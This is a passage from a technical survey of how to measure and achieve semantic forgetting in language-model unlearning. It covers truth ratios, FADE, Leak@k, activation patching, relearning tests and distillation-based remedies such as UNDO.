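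The case for blocking deductions is strongest for hazardous knowledge, because the harm depends on whether a user can obtain the dangerous result, not on which document the model learned it from. But blocking them can mean losing a lot of useful knowledge. *UnUnlearning* gives the example of a model that should answer school chemistry questions but not know how to make a bomb. If the dangerous answer follows from permitted chemistry, the developer has to remove some of that chemistry or control the model's use in another way. Removing a premise may not be enough, because a user who knows it can type it into the prompt.

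Even after deciding to block a deduction, a developer has no single ideal model to aim for. Removing the fact that Jaan is Ilse's brother gives a different ideal from removing the fact that Peeter is Jaan's father. Suppose the first model assigns probability 0.90 to "Peeter" as the answer to who Jaan's father is, and the second assigns it 0.02. Their distance on this question is at least 0.88, so by the triangle inequality any unlearned model is at least 0.44 away from one of them. Real cases can offer many more choices: by sampling, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets for over half of the facts in their family data.

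The recall measure uses whichever minimal set the method comes closest to removing, and a minimum cut selects the set that the model holds with the least confidence. Neither depends on whom the premises are about. In the example with confidences of 90 and 60 per cent, the minimum cut would remove the fact of who Jaan's father is, although Jaan has not asked the developer to remove anything. Removing the link between brother and sister would protect Ilse equally well, but it would also remove a fact about Jaan.

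## How can one measure whether the meaning has been forgotten?

Semantic forgetting requires an unlearned model to answer every wording of a question as the ideal model would. A tester can ask only some of the possible questions, often has no ideal model to compare against, and needs a way to recognise the fact in a reply. The usual ways of working around these problems can make a model seem to have forgotten more than it has.

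### Which answer to look for

An obvious test is to check how probable the correct answer still is. Fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording it used, however, so Maini and colleagues test a paraphrase of the answer instead. They compare it with five false answers in a similar format, using the truth ratio:

R = (average of p(false answer | x)^(1/n) over the five false answers) / p(paraphrase | x)^(1/n)

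Here n is the number of tokens in the answer being scored. Suppose the original model gives "Marant's birthplace is Tartu" an average probability of 0.60 per token and gives false versions, which name Riga, Vilnius or another city, 0.15. R is then 0.25. If unlearning changes these figures to 0.20 and 0.18, R rises to 0.90, and the true version is only slightly more probable than the false ones.

TOFU's forget quality compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retrained one. Let F(r) be the share of forget-set questions with a truth ratio of at most r. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes the largest gap between the two models' curves,

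D = largest value of |F_U(r) − F_O(r)| over all r

and computes a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues use 0.05 as the threshold for success. Many later papers report the base-10 logarithm of the p-value.

The score depends heavily on the reference answer. In the gradient ascent test by Cho and colleagues, it improved from −20.73 to −5.03 with the paraphrased answers but was −31.05 with the original ones. The model still replied, word for word, that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. An exact test on the 40 questions in this forget set can't give a score below about −22.7, so the −31.05 must come from some other calculation. It is a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size.

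A score of −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 100,000. That is also below the 0.05 threshold, so the test does not show that this model has forgotten. A table that ranks methods by forget quality makes it easy to mistake the improvement for progress.

A p-value also depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. If D is 0.2, the p-value is about 0.4 with 40 questions per model and about 0.0000002 with 400, so the same gap passes the test with 40 questions and fails it with 400. The test ignores which ratio belongs to which question, so an unlearned model that retained one fact and over-suppressed another could produce the same curve as the retrained model.

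Using several reference answers, always including the original, makes the first problem smaller. Reporting the gap for each question avoids the other two.

### Testing the measure itself

Researchers can also check a measure on models whose knowledge they control. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on data that included TOFU's forget set in various formats, and 30 on similar data without it. For each measure, they calculated how often a randomly chosen model from the first group scored higher than one from the second. The result is 1 for a perfect measure and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance.

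In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) repeated this for 20 measures and also tested their stability. They took models that a measure had classified as successfully unlearned, stored their parameters less precisely or trained them briefly on the forget set, and applied the measure again. If the measure is stable, its score should barely change when precision is lost, and should change after the training as it does for a retrained model. The table shows some of the measures that use only a model's outputs.

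| Measure | Separates models with and without the facts | Stability (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.379 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.859 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.816 | 0.757 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.722 | 0.333 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.707 | 0.875 |

Extraction strength measures how little of an answer's opening a model needs to complete the rest. It has the best balance of the five measures. The truth ratio separates the two groups best, but its results for unlearned models often no longer hold after further training.

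None of the 60 models used for the first column had gone through unlearning, so none had lost one wording and kept the others. A measure can therefore do well in that column and still miss superficial forgetting. This is why the truth ratio can score 0.947 but mislead in the case of the florist's son. All the results also come from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and one benchmark.

### Comparing whole distributions

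Cho and colleagues' own remedy is to drop fixed reference answers. Their metric, FADE, samples answers from both models and checks how probable each model finds the other's:

FADE = average of log(pO(y | x) / pU(y | x)) over answers y sampled from the ideal model
+ average of log(pU(y | x) / pO(y | x)) over answers y sampled from the unlearned model

FADE is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions. Each average is estimated from 100 answers per question. Models retrained with different random seeds also differ by chance, so the FADE between them serves as a realistic target.

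None of the five methods tested on Llama-3.1-8B reached that target. NPO and DPO levelled off far above it. Gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further away the longer they ran, and many models ended up further from the retrained model than before unlearning.

For example, when asked about the profession of a fictitious author's father, a retrained model guessed videographer, dermatologist or massage therapist. After gradient ascent, all these guesses were practically impossible, and in 100 attempts the model only repeated the word "narratives".

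FADE penalizes such damage far more than a leak. In the earlier example, the ideal model admits ignorance with probability 0.60 and names Riga with 0.25, Vilnius with 0.13 and Tartu with 0.02. An original model that names Tartu with probability 0.90, and divides the rest in the ideal model's proportions, has a FADE of 5.4. A model that writes only gibberish after unlearning has a FADE of about 199, if it gives each of the ideal model's answers a probability of e^−100 and the ideal model gives the gibberish the same probability. The gibberish model is easier to distinguish from the ideal one, but it no longer reveals where Marant was born, while the original model does so nine times in ten.

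A developer therefore can't tell from a high FADE whether the problem is a leak or damage. They can distinguish the two by sorting the sampled answers by meaning and comparing the totals, as in the definition of semantic forgetting.

FADE covers every wording of the answer, because any answer can turn up in the samples, but only for the questions that the tester supplies. A model could get a perfect FADE score on "Where was Ilse Marant born?" and still name Tartu when asked the same question in German.

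### Endless wordings of the question

A tester who can't ask every question can draw wordings at random, for instance by having a language model write paraphrases. Suppose that a share s of all the paraphrases it could write would make the model leak. The probability that n independent draws contain none of them is (1 − s)^n. If no leak occurs, the tester can reject every s for which this probability is below 0.05, which leaves

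s ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

with 95 per cent confidence, because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. No leak in 100 paraphrases means that fewer than about 3 per cent leak, and no leak in 300 means fewer than about 1 per cent.

The bound applies only to paraphrases from the same source as those tested. If the language model writes questions only in English, 300 clean results don't show how the unlearned model would answer in German. Fifteen near copies of one sentence are also weaker evidence than fifteen independently drawn paraphrases.

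The bound also doesn't cover the single worst wording. If one paraphrase in a million makes the model reveal Tartu every time, a sample of 300 has a 0.03 per cent chance of including it. A user who finds that wording can share it with everyone else. To look for the worst case, the tester has to search, following up the wordings that come closest to leaking. A search can prove that a leak exists, but it can't rule one out.

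A sensible compromise is to divide the wordings into kinds, such as reverse questions, multiple-choice items and each language, and sample each kind separately. Averaging then can't hide weak spots found in earlier benchmarks, such as a change of script. This requires a larger sample. To be 95 per cent confident about ten kinds at once, a tester can allow each a 0.5 per cent chance of error, which raises the upper bound on the leaking share from 3/n to 5.3/n when none of n paraphrases leaks. Showing that the share is below 1 per cent in all ten kinds then takes about 530 paraphrases of each, with no leaks.

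### One answer or many

Many tests record only a model's answer under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. A model that gives "Riga" a probability of 0.51 and "Tartu" 0.49 would always answer Riga in such a test. But chatbots usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so users would see Tartu about half the time.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, therefore sample many answers to each question and calculate an upper bound on the probability that the next answer leaks. With c leaks in n answers, the bound is the 95 per cent quantile of a beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and n − c. If c is 0, the bound reduces to the formula for paraphrases above.

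Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama-2 from which other researchers had tried to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the removal had worked, but with sampling, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10 per cent for 38 per cent of the questions. The bound allows for sampling error, so the true leak rates are probably somewhat lower. Scholten and colleagues also point out that their guarantees hold only for fixed prompts. FADE has the same limitation.

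A persistent user can ask more than once. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, and c of n samples leak, the estimate for one question is

Leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of such choices without a leak. With 4 leaks in 200 samples, a single answer leaks 2 per cent of the time, but at least one of 64 leaks 79 per cent of the time.

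The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-1B after unlearning 10 per cent of the fictitious authors in TOFU. An entailment model classified each answer by whether it contained the fact. The last column gives residual access, calculated from their figures, where 0 matches the retrained model and 1 matches the original. LoUK is another unlearning method. RULE is their own method, which adds the model's answers that still reveal the facts to the forget set during training.

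| Model | Leak@1 | Leak@128 | Residual access at 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 | 1 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.835 | 0.81 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.47 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.602 | −0.08 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 | −2.20 |

The retrained model is the baseline for the other rows in the table. It never saw the facts, but for 62 per cent of the questions at least one of its 128 answers passed as correct. Some of these will be lucky guesses about a genre or a profession, and others may be errors of the entailment model. NPO's 0.745 is only about 0.125 above this baseline, so its unlearning failed less completely than it seems from the raw score.

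Measuring leakage at one value of k isn't enough. For example, LoUK leaks much less than the retrained model in a single answer (k = 1) but about as much over 128 answers (k = 128).

Averages over samples can also hide changes. The NPO model leaked the answers to 19 per cent of 400 questions with greedy decoding, and to 20.5 per cent on average with sampling. The overall rate barely moved because two changes nearly cancelled out. Sampling raised the leak rate from zero to 10.7 per cent for questions that had seemed safe with greedy decoding, and lowered it from 100 to 62.4 per cent for the rest.

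Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough to reach a total probability of p. With p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with the number of attempts. A company that runs its own chatbot can choose such a setting, but it loses that control once it publishes the model's parameters. A test for an open model should therefore sample from the full distribution.

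### Deciding whether a reply contains the fact

Calculating answer probabilities takes little compute and gives exact values, but it covers only the answers the tester thought of. Generated text can reveal the fact in any wording, though a person or a program then has to recognise it.

Counting shared words is a poor way to measure whether a model has forgotten the meaning. The correct answer to one TOFU question is that Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in Historical Fiction. Reisizadeh and colleagues report a reply that she predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy. This reply scored 0.8 out of 1 on ROUGE, which measures word overlap, because it differs from the correct answer mainly in the genre it names. Its embedding similarity to the correct answer was 0.826, only slightly below the 0.868 of a correct reply to another question. An entailment model and a language model acting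 as judge both rejected the reply about fantasy.

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of recognition but can miss a leak. In one WMDP example, a model trained with RMU chose a wrong option, but its explanation included part of the correct answer.

A language model is probably the best judge available for large tests, if it is asked a narrow question. For TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether a reply conveys the essential information in the correct answer, yes or no. Skow and colleagues had their judge separate full leaks, partial leaks, replies that switch language, and gibberish. These categories are more useful than a yes or no, because gibberish and a plausible wrong guess both count as "no leak" but imply very different things about the model.

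Judges make mistakes, and a tester can estimate how many by labelling a few hundred replies by hand. If the judge detects a share t of real leaks and wrongly reports a share f of harmless replies, the true leak rate L follows from the reported rate:

L = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

With t at 0.90, f at 0.05 and a reported rate of 8 per cent, the true rate is about 3.5 per cent.

This correction works for averages, but worst-case rules are much more sensitive to false alarms. Peleg and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if none of 45 queries reveals it. If a judge wrongly reported 1 per cent of harmless replies as leaks, and its errors were independent, it would find at least one leak for 36 per cent of the facts that a model had completely forgotten. With 128 replies per fact, the figure would be 72 per cent. Since a single reply can change the verdict, a person should read every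 reply that the judge reports as a leak, which is feasible if there are few. Leaks that the judge misses are harder to find, and require a random check of the remaining replies.

### When there is no retrained model

Someone testing a deployed chatbot usually has no retrained model for comparison. Peleg and colleagues accept this limitation and use facts from the model's original training, arguing that inserted facts don't reflect how a deployed model's knowledge is intertwined.

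The developer could roughly estimate the guessing rate by putting the same questions, in the same wordings, to an older model trained before the web pages about Marant appeared. The developer could also ask the original model about invented composers with similar names. If it places 2 per cent of them in Tartu on the direct question, and 30 per cent when the question mentions an Estonian city, these are reasonable estimates of how often a model that knew nothing about Marant would answer Tartu under each wording. Neither method is exact, since an older model differs in many other ways and a model may treat an unknown name differently from a half-known one.

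Even a real retrained model is a noisy standard for a single question. Cho and colleagues trained three with different random seeds and describe the models' guesses as consistent. All three favour the same few professions for the author's father, but the figures for "a professional videographer" correspond to probabilities of about 0.30, 0.06 and 0.002. If an unlearned model never gave that answer, a tester who had only the first retrained model would conclude that it gave the answer too rarely, while a tester who had only the third would see nothing wrong. Several retrained models give a range, and differences within that range mean little.

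Even without a substitute, a tester can compare the unlearned model's answers across different wordings of a question. If the answers differ greatly and no hint in the wording explains why, unlearning has failed. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence of success, because a model can retain answers that its outputs don't reveal. Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered such answers from models' activations.

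### Scores below the ideal model

RULE's leak score of 0.041 in 128 answers is far too low compared with the retrained model's, because RULE's model avoids correct guesses that a model without the facts would often make. Someone who asks enough questions could notice which authors it never guesses right about. By most leak measures, the score would still be excellent, because lower counts as better.

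For hazardous knowledge, this may be harmless or even welcome, but it is a problem if the deletion itself should stay secret.

A very low score can also be a sign of a broken model. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that a model trained with NPO scored 26 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, about the level of guessing, however many answers they sampled. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90 per cent of the time. When they asked for free text instead, the model produced gibberish. Its low score reflected a general failure to respond to such questions rather than ignorance of the answers.

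Such shortfalls can cancel out leaks in an average, so a test should report the average excess above the ideal and the average shortfall below it separately.

### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

To keep longer training from deciding a comparison, Skow and colleagues stop every method at the same amount of forgetting on the wordings it trains on. At each checkpoint t, they compute

progress = (pFT − p_t) / (pFT − pO)

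for each training language, where p_t is the average probability of the correct answers. (They add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) They keep the first checkpoint at which progress averages at least 0.95 across the training languages and is at least 0.90 in each. Only then do they test other languages. In the example with probabilities of 0.90 before unlearning and 0.02 under the ideal model, a method with one training language would stop when the probability reached 0.064.

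The rule keeps a method from looking thorough just because it has destroyed the model, or gentle just because it has barely started. But the rule applies to an average over facts. If 5 of 100 facts keep a probability of 0.90 and the other 95 fall to 0.02, the average is 0.064, and training stops before those 5 facts are forgotten. A minimum for each fact, like the one for each language, would prevent this.

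Hwang and colleagues instead match methods by how much they preserve, which suits a developer with a fixed limit on damage. Matching methods by how much forgetting they cause is better for testing whether forgetting spreads from one wording to others. Otherwise, a method that caused little forgetting on any wording would be hard to tell from one that caused forgetting only on the trained wording.

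### A short protocol

For one fact or a small group of facts, the points above lead to the following test.

1. Specify the ideal model that the request calls for. Retrain it with several seeds if possible, and otherwise estimate guessing rates from an older model or from comparable invented facts.
2. List the kinds of wording to cover, including question formats, reverse questions, scripts, and the languages of both question and answer. Let a different language model write the test questions from the one that wrote the training questions.
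3. Stop every unlearning method at the same progress on the trained wording, with a minimum for each fact.
4. Draw random wordings of each kind and sample many answers to each from the full distribution. Do the same with the ideal model or its substitute.
5. Have a judge sort the replies into full leaks, partial leaks, wrong guesses, refusals and gibberish, without knowing which model wrote them. Check all reported leaks and a random part of the rest by hand.
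6. For each kind of wording, report the leak rate with its upper bound, the average excess and shortfall relative to the ideal model, and the largest excess found.
7. Search separately for the worst wording, starting from those with the largest excess, and report how many attempts the search took.
8. Put questions of the same kinds about neighbouring facts to the model, so that a general inability to answer doesn't pass for forgetting.

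## Does the same answer under every wording show that the fact has left the model?

All these tests measure only a model's answers. A model could pass them in every format and language and still have Marant's birthplace in its parameters, or even represent it in its activations each time someone asks. That isn't a failure under the definition of semantic forgetting, which is based only on comparing outputs.

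### Information that the final layer ignores

Reisizadeh and colleagues describe mathematically how a model could represent a fact without revealing it. Before each token, the model's last hidden layer produces a list of activations, R. The final layer multiplies R by a matrix W and adds constants to get the logits, which determine the probabilities of the next token, Z. Let S be the meaning of the correct answer, such as a birthplace, and let C be the context (the prompt and the answer so far).

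The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. Suppose that moving R by one unit in a direction v changes every logit by nearly the same amount:

Wv = λ·1 + u, where no entry of u exceeds ε in size

Here 1 is a list of ones, λ is the shared change and u is the remainder. Such a direction is called ε-insensitive. If ε is 0, moving R any distance along v does not change any token's probability.

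Now suppose that the position of R along v depends on the meaning S. Reisizadeh and colleagues write this position as μ_S + ζ, where μ_S is the average for each meaning and ζ is normally distributed noise with variance τ². They prove two bounds:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ · log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)
I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S)

The mutual information I(A; B) is how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. The entropy power N(μ_S) measures how widely μ_S is spread, and equals its variance if μ_S is normally distributed. If that variance is 100, τ is 1 and ε is 0.001, the hidden state has at least 2.3 units of information about S, enough to tell ten equally likely cities apart, while the output has at most 0.0001 units.

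The first bound holds because the position along v is a noisy reading of μ_S, and R contains at least as much information as that position. The second holds because changing the meaning from s to s′ moves R along v by μ_s − μ_s′, and apart from a shift shared by all logits, no logit changes by more than ε times that distance. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two output distributions is therefore at most ½ε²(μ_s − μ_s′)², and averaging over pairs of meanings gives the variance of μ_S.

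The two bounds are hard to compare because only the second holds the context fixed. In an ordinary language model, C determines R completely, so R and Z add no information about S once C is known. The second quantity is then zero even if unlearning has removed nothing. The proof assumes that R contains noise independent of the context, which such a model doesn't have. The first bound is also zero if S has a finite number of possible values, such as a list of cities, because the entropy power is then zero.

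The main idea does not depend on these quantities. Suppose two models have the same final layer, and their hidden states on a question about Marant differ only by a distance a along v. By the same step of the proof, the divergence between their outputs is at most ½ε²a², so their total variation distance is at most εa/2. If ε is 0.001 and a is 10, no token's probability differs by more than half a percentage point. Users would therefore notice almost no difference even if one hidden state represented Tartu and the other Riga.

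Hidden states can therefore differ while the outputs stay the same, but the theorem does not show that any unlearning method produces this result. It assumes that hidden states can change in some direction without affecting the outputs. Such a change would have to shift all the logits equally. In general, no direction does this, because the final layer computes tens of thousands of logits from a few thousand activations. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of a similar mismatch in practice. It found that many methods appear to work mainly because the last-layer features no longer fit the classifier, while the hidden features still distinguish the classes well.

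### Probes trained on hidden layers

Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for hidden facts in language models by training a probe for each layer. Each probe starts as a copy of the unlearned model's final layer and is trained to generate forget-set answers from one layer's activations, while the rest of the model stays fixed. They trained the probes on 80 per cent of the question-answer pairs and tested them on the rest.

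On TOFU, nearly all the methods leaked more from hidden layers than from the output. In one question on MUSE's news articles, the correct answer was the year of a party, 2005. Models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and a variant of NPO gave 2004, 2000 and 2001, but the probes at layer 28 of all three gave 2005.

The contrast was clearest on WMDP's biology questions, where gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO scored almost zero at the output but the probes still recovered substantial knowledge. On the multiple-choice version, RMU had the lowest accuracy, at 31.2 per cent compared with 41.6 for SimNPO and 42.5 for NPO, but it leaked much more than either of them when the probes generated free text.

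On the other two benchmarks, many outputs still contained the facts, so hidden leakage is less surprising there. NPO reduced recitation of the news articles from 56.3 to 0.3 on a scale of 100, but the score on questions about them fell only from 63.7 to 41.3. On TOFU, unlearning lowered the share of correct answers from 26.7 per cent to between 15.6 and 22.4 per cent. The lowest figure is close to the 16.9 per cent that a retrained model scored in the Leak@k experiments.

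A trained probe may also give the right answer because it learned the fact during its own training. These probes have over a hundred million parameters and are trained on forget-set answers. Testing on held-out questions prevents a probe from memorising the tested pairs, but a random split puts about 16 of TOFU's 20 questions about each author in the training set, so a probe can learn an author's genre from one answer and repeat it in another.

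A probe trained in the same way on a model that never had the facts would settle this. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare unlearned models with the original, but not with one retrained without the facts. Without that baseline, we cannot tell how much of a probe's score comes from what the model retained and how much from the probe's own training or from chance.

### A test without a trained probe

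Lee, Kim and Jo avoid the problem by using the original model as the reader, a technique called activation patching. The original model processes a question together with its answer. At one layer, they replace its activations at the positions where it predicts the fact, first with those of a retrained model and then with those of the unlearned model. Each time, they measure how far the log-probability of the fact drops. The erasure at that layer is

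(drop with the unlearned model's activations) / (drop with the retrained model's activations)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the original model gives Tartu a probability of 0.90. The retrained model's activations lower it to 0.02, a drop of 3.81 in the logarithm, and the unlearned model's lower it to 0.60, a drop of 0.41. Erasure at this layer is then 0.11. Any help from the original model's own layers affects both drops, so the retrained model provides the baseline that the trained probes lack.

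The depth score averages erasure over the layers where the retrained model's activations make a difference, giving more weight to larger differences. Lee, Kim and Jo checked the score on models retrained without a tenth or half of the authors to be forgotten. The scores were 0.15 and 0.50, close to the shares left out.

The table shows scores for Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, using the settings that did best on other criteria. AltPO trains the model against the true answers and towards plausible alternatives. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own predictions with adjusted logits.

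| Method | Depth score |
|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.87 |
| AltPO | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | 0.74 |
| DPO towards a refusal | 0.69 |
| RMU | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 |
| Refusal tuning | 0.25 |

A depth score threshold of 0.77 best separates models trained with the facts from models trained without them, and only UNDIAL and AltPO exceed it. UNDIAL did very badly on tests of whether an outsider can detect what the model was trained on, so a high score isn't sufficient either.

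Depth also varies with the type of question. In one model trained to refuse, the score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for questions about names, titles and other facts. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" works as a negation of "yes" but is unrelated in meaning to a name, so replacing a name with it changes only the output.

The erasure score also depends on how the hidden layers are read. For the answer "historical fiction", reading them directly through the model's final layer gave a score of 0.80, while patching them into the original model gave 0.21. Unlearning had apparently shifted the activations into a form that the final layer could not decode but the original model's remaining layers could. But patching can count damage as erasure, because scrambled activations also make the original model fail.

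Some unlearning seems to reach the hidden layers. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses an internal readout to estimate whether a model recognises an item. After RMU, recognition in Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the baseline of 0.35 for items the model doesn't know. This seems to conflict with the generative probes, which recovered a lot of knowledge after RMU. The experiments used different models and readouts, so RMU may have removed the knowledge in one case, or put it in a form that one readout couldn't detect.

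### How easily the answers return

Further training can also test what remains. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed that forgotten answers can return after a little training on data that doesn't contain them. The wording of that data matters, since Yoon and colleagues found that training on sentences with a similar pattern restored more names than training on sentences with a shared subject.

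Xu, Yue and colleagues (*Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, 2026) studied how often such forgetting can be reversed. They made the model Yi-6B unlearn research abstracts and code, then trained it briefly on the forget set. The table shows results after 100 removal requests in a row. The original model's accuracy was 78.9 per cent on the material to forget and 65.5 per cent on the material to keep.

| Method and learning rate in unlearning | To forget: unlearned → trained again | To keep: unlearned → trained again |
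|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 |
| Gradient ascent, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 |
| NPO, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 51.0 → 82.7 | 52.3 → 65.5 |

The first column is weak evidence that the model had retained the forget set, because it could have learned the same texts again. Accuracy in that column even rose above the original level. The second column is stronger evidence of retained knowledge, because accuracy on the other material returned almost completely even though the new training contained only forget-set texts. The model had evidently kept that knowledge but lost access to it. At the highest learning rate, neither accuracy recovered, and the model was ruined.

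A fair test gives a retrained model the same further training. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports one such comparison with image classifiers. For a typical class, relearning raised the accuracy of a classifier retrained without that class from 0 to about 66 per cent, while a classifier that had unlearned the class reached only about 24 per cent. Recovery alone therefore doesn't prove that a model still had the information. Yoon and colleagues included such a control in their experiment.

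Xu, Yue and colleagues also compared activations before and after unlearning. With gradient ascent, the average distance from the original model was about 12 at the middle learning rate and 133 at the highest, so small distances went with recovery. But closeness to the original activations is poor evidence of whether a model still holds a particular fact. Of the measures Lee, Kim and Jo tested, a standard measure of activation similarity was the worst at separating models with the facts from models without them, scoring 0.65 where chance gives 0.5.

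Xu, Yue and colleagues report one case of targeted forgetting that seemed irreversible. A method that changes only influential parameters lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent, and later training on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5. But accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep also fell, from 65.5 to 51.4 per cent. They also tested recovery without any of the forget set, although a tenth of it had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments.

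### Two models with the same outputs and different pasts

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether matching an ideal model's outputs is enough. They trained a small language model on English and Korean text and an ideal model on the English text alone. They then distilled the ideal model into two students, training each to reproduce its probabilities. One student started from the bilingual model's parameters and the other from random parameters.

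Both students matched the teacher almost perfectly, with a divergence close to zero. Lee, Foote and colleagues then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started from the bilingual model learned Korean quickly, while the other student learned it about as slowly as the ideal model. The result was the same at every learning rate they tried, and when the task was to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

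Before the Korean training, a test of outputs would have rated both students as nearly ideal. They differed only in their parameters, which still reflected their starting points. Closeness of outputs therefore can't be a full account of forgetting if forgetting also means that the information is hard to recover. A stronger condition would give the unlearned and the ideal model the same further training T, and require

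D(pU after T(· | x), pO after T(· | x)) ≤ e

for every prompt x in E(f) and every T within a set budget. The first student fails this condition, although it passes the version without T.

The experiment concerns broad skills such as Korean, which involve much more for a model to retain than one birthplace. Any model can learn where Marant was born from a few new sentences, so fast relearning would be weak evidence that the unlearned model had kept the fact. A test for a single fact would need to train both the unlearned model and the ideal one on data that doesn't state the fact, then check whether it comes back only in the unlearned model.

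### When outputs are all that matters

All this evidence may not matter when someone can only query a chatbot, because they see only its outputs. If those match the ideal model's on every prompt, the user can't learn anything from the hidden layers, however much they contain. If a company never publishes its model, protecting users' privacy may require only that its outputs be close to the ideal model's.

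The reply depends on a claim about "every prompt", and no test can cover every prompt. Even on a single prompt, a test can miss a leak that repeated sampling reveals, as Reisizadeh and colleagues found with Leak@k. Hidden knowledge is therefore a reason to search harder for a wording that brings it out.

The reply also fails once anyone can change the model. People who download its parameters or use a company's fine-tuning service can train it further, and the developer may accidentally undo the suppression in a later update. Hiding the false accusation against Dorian also would not satisfy him, since he wants it gone from the model.

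### Distillation as a remedy

The result for the student with random parameters suggests a remedy: unlearn first, then distil the unlearned model into a new one. An ideal teacher isn't available in practice, so Lee, Foote and colleagues used as teachers models unlearned by gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes predictions on forget-set text as uncertain as possible. Each new student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

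Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly and then repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO. The damaged parameters are

θ = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise and β sets its strength. With α at 0, nothing changes. Increasing α removes more of the old parameters, which makes relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

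UNDO's results on a more realistic task were weaker. It made Gemma-2-2B more resistant to relearning WMDP's hazardous knowledge, but the model's score on a broad test of academic subjects fell by 4.88 per cent on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general performance. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training.

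Distillation can also pass on whatever the teacher's outputs still reveal. On arithmetic, RMU left 6.8 per cent accuracy on the problems to forget and 62 per cent on those to keep, compared with 1.3 and 80 per cent for the uncertainty method. The student distilled from the RMU model also relearned the forgotten problems more easily. If a teacher no longer answers the English question about Marant but still gives Tartu a high probability in German, a student distilled on German text about her can learn her birthplace from the teacher. The developer therefore has to remove the fact under all wordings before distillation.

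## Which methods aim at meaning, and what do they cost?

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU rarely remove a fact under every wording. To cover more wordings, researchers have varied the training examples, trained models to give a different answer, and changed how a model represents the subject internally.

### More varied questions

If unlearning suppresses a sentence pattern because the forget set is uniform, an obvious remedy is to vary the sentences, which Yoon and colleagues call syntactic diversification. They had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions about authors' full names, kept the versions least like the original template, and applied gradient ascent to these questions paired with the original answers.

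After 50 steps of this unlearning, training on name questions about other authors no longer brought back any of the forgotten names. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, which limited the damage. On questions it should still answer, its word overlap with the correct answers was 0.41, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original questions. But an intact model scores close to 1, so gradient ascent still damaged the model a lot.

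SUITE's training data varies the content of the questions as well as their wording, with 750 direct and reverse questions for each topic. Peleg and colleagues found that training on this full set instead of direct questions alone reduced leakage of the Challenger facts for every method they compared except RMU. With PDU, which pushes a model towards equal probabilities for all tokens, the share of facts that at least one query revealed fell from 92 to 36 per cent. With JensUn, which trains a model to say "No idea", that share fell from 12 per cent to zero.

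Most methods also preserved more knowledge with the full set. The share of retain questions answered correctly rose from 24 to 45 per cent for gradient difference and from 40 to 47 per cent for PDU, close to the original model's 51. For NPO, it fell from 41 to 40 per cent.

This approach requires human work and computation before unlearning starts. Someone has to list the facts to remove and write questions about neighbouring facts, and Peleg and colleagues checked the output of their language models by hand. This work is manageable for Marant's birthplace but much harder for everything a model learned from a novel.

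### A few languages instead of all of them

Varying the language takes more work, because a developer would need the forget set in every language users might try. Unlearning in many languages also does more damage. Skow and colleagues therefore ask in which few languages unlearning a fact would do the most to remove it from the others.

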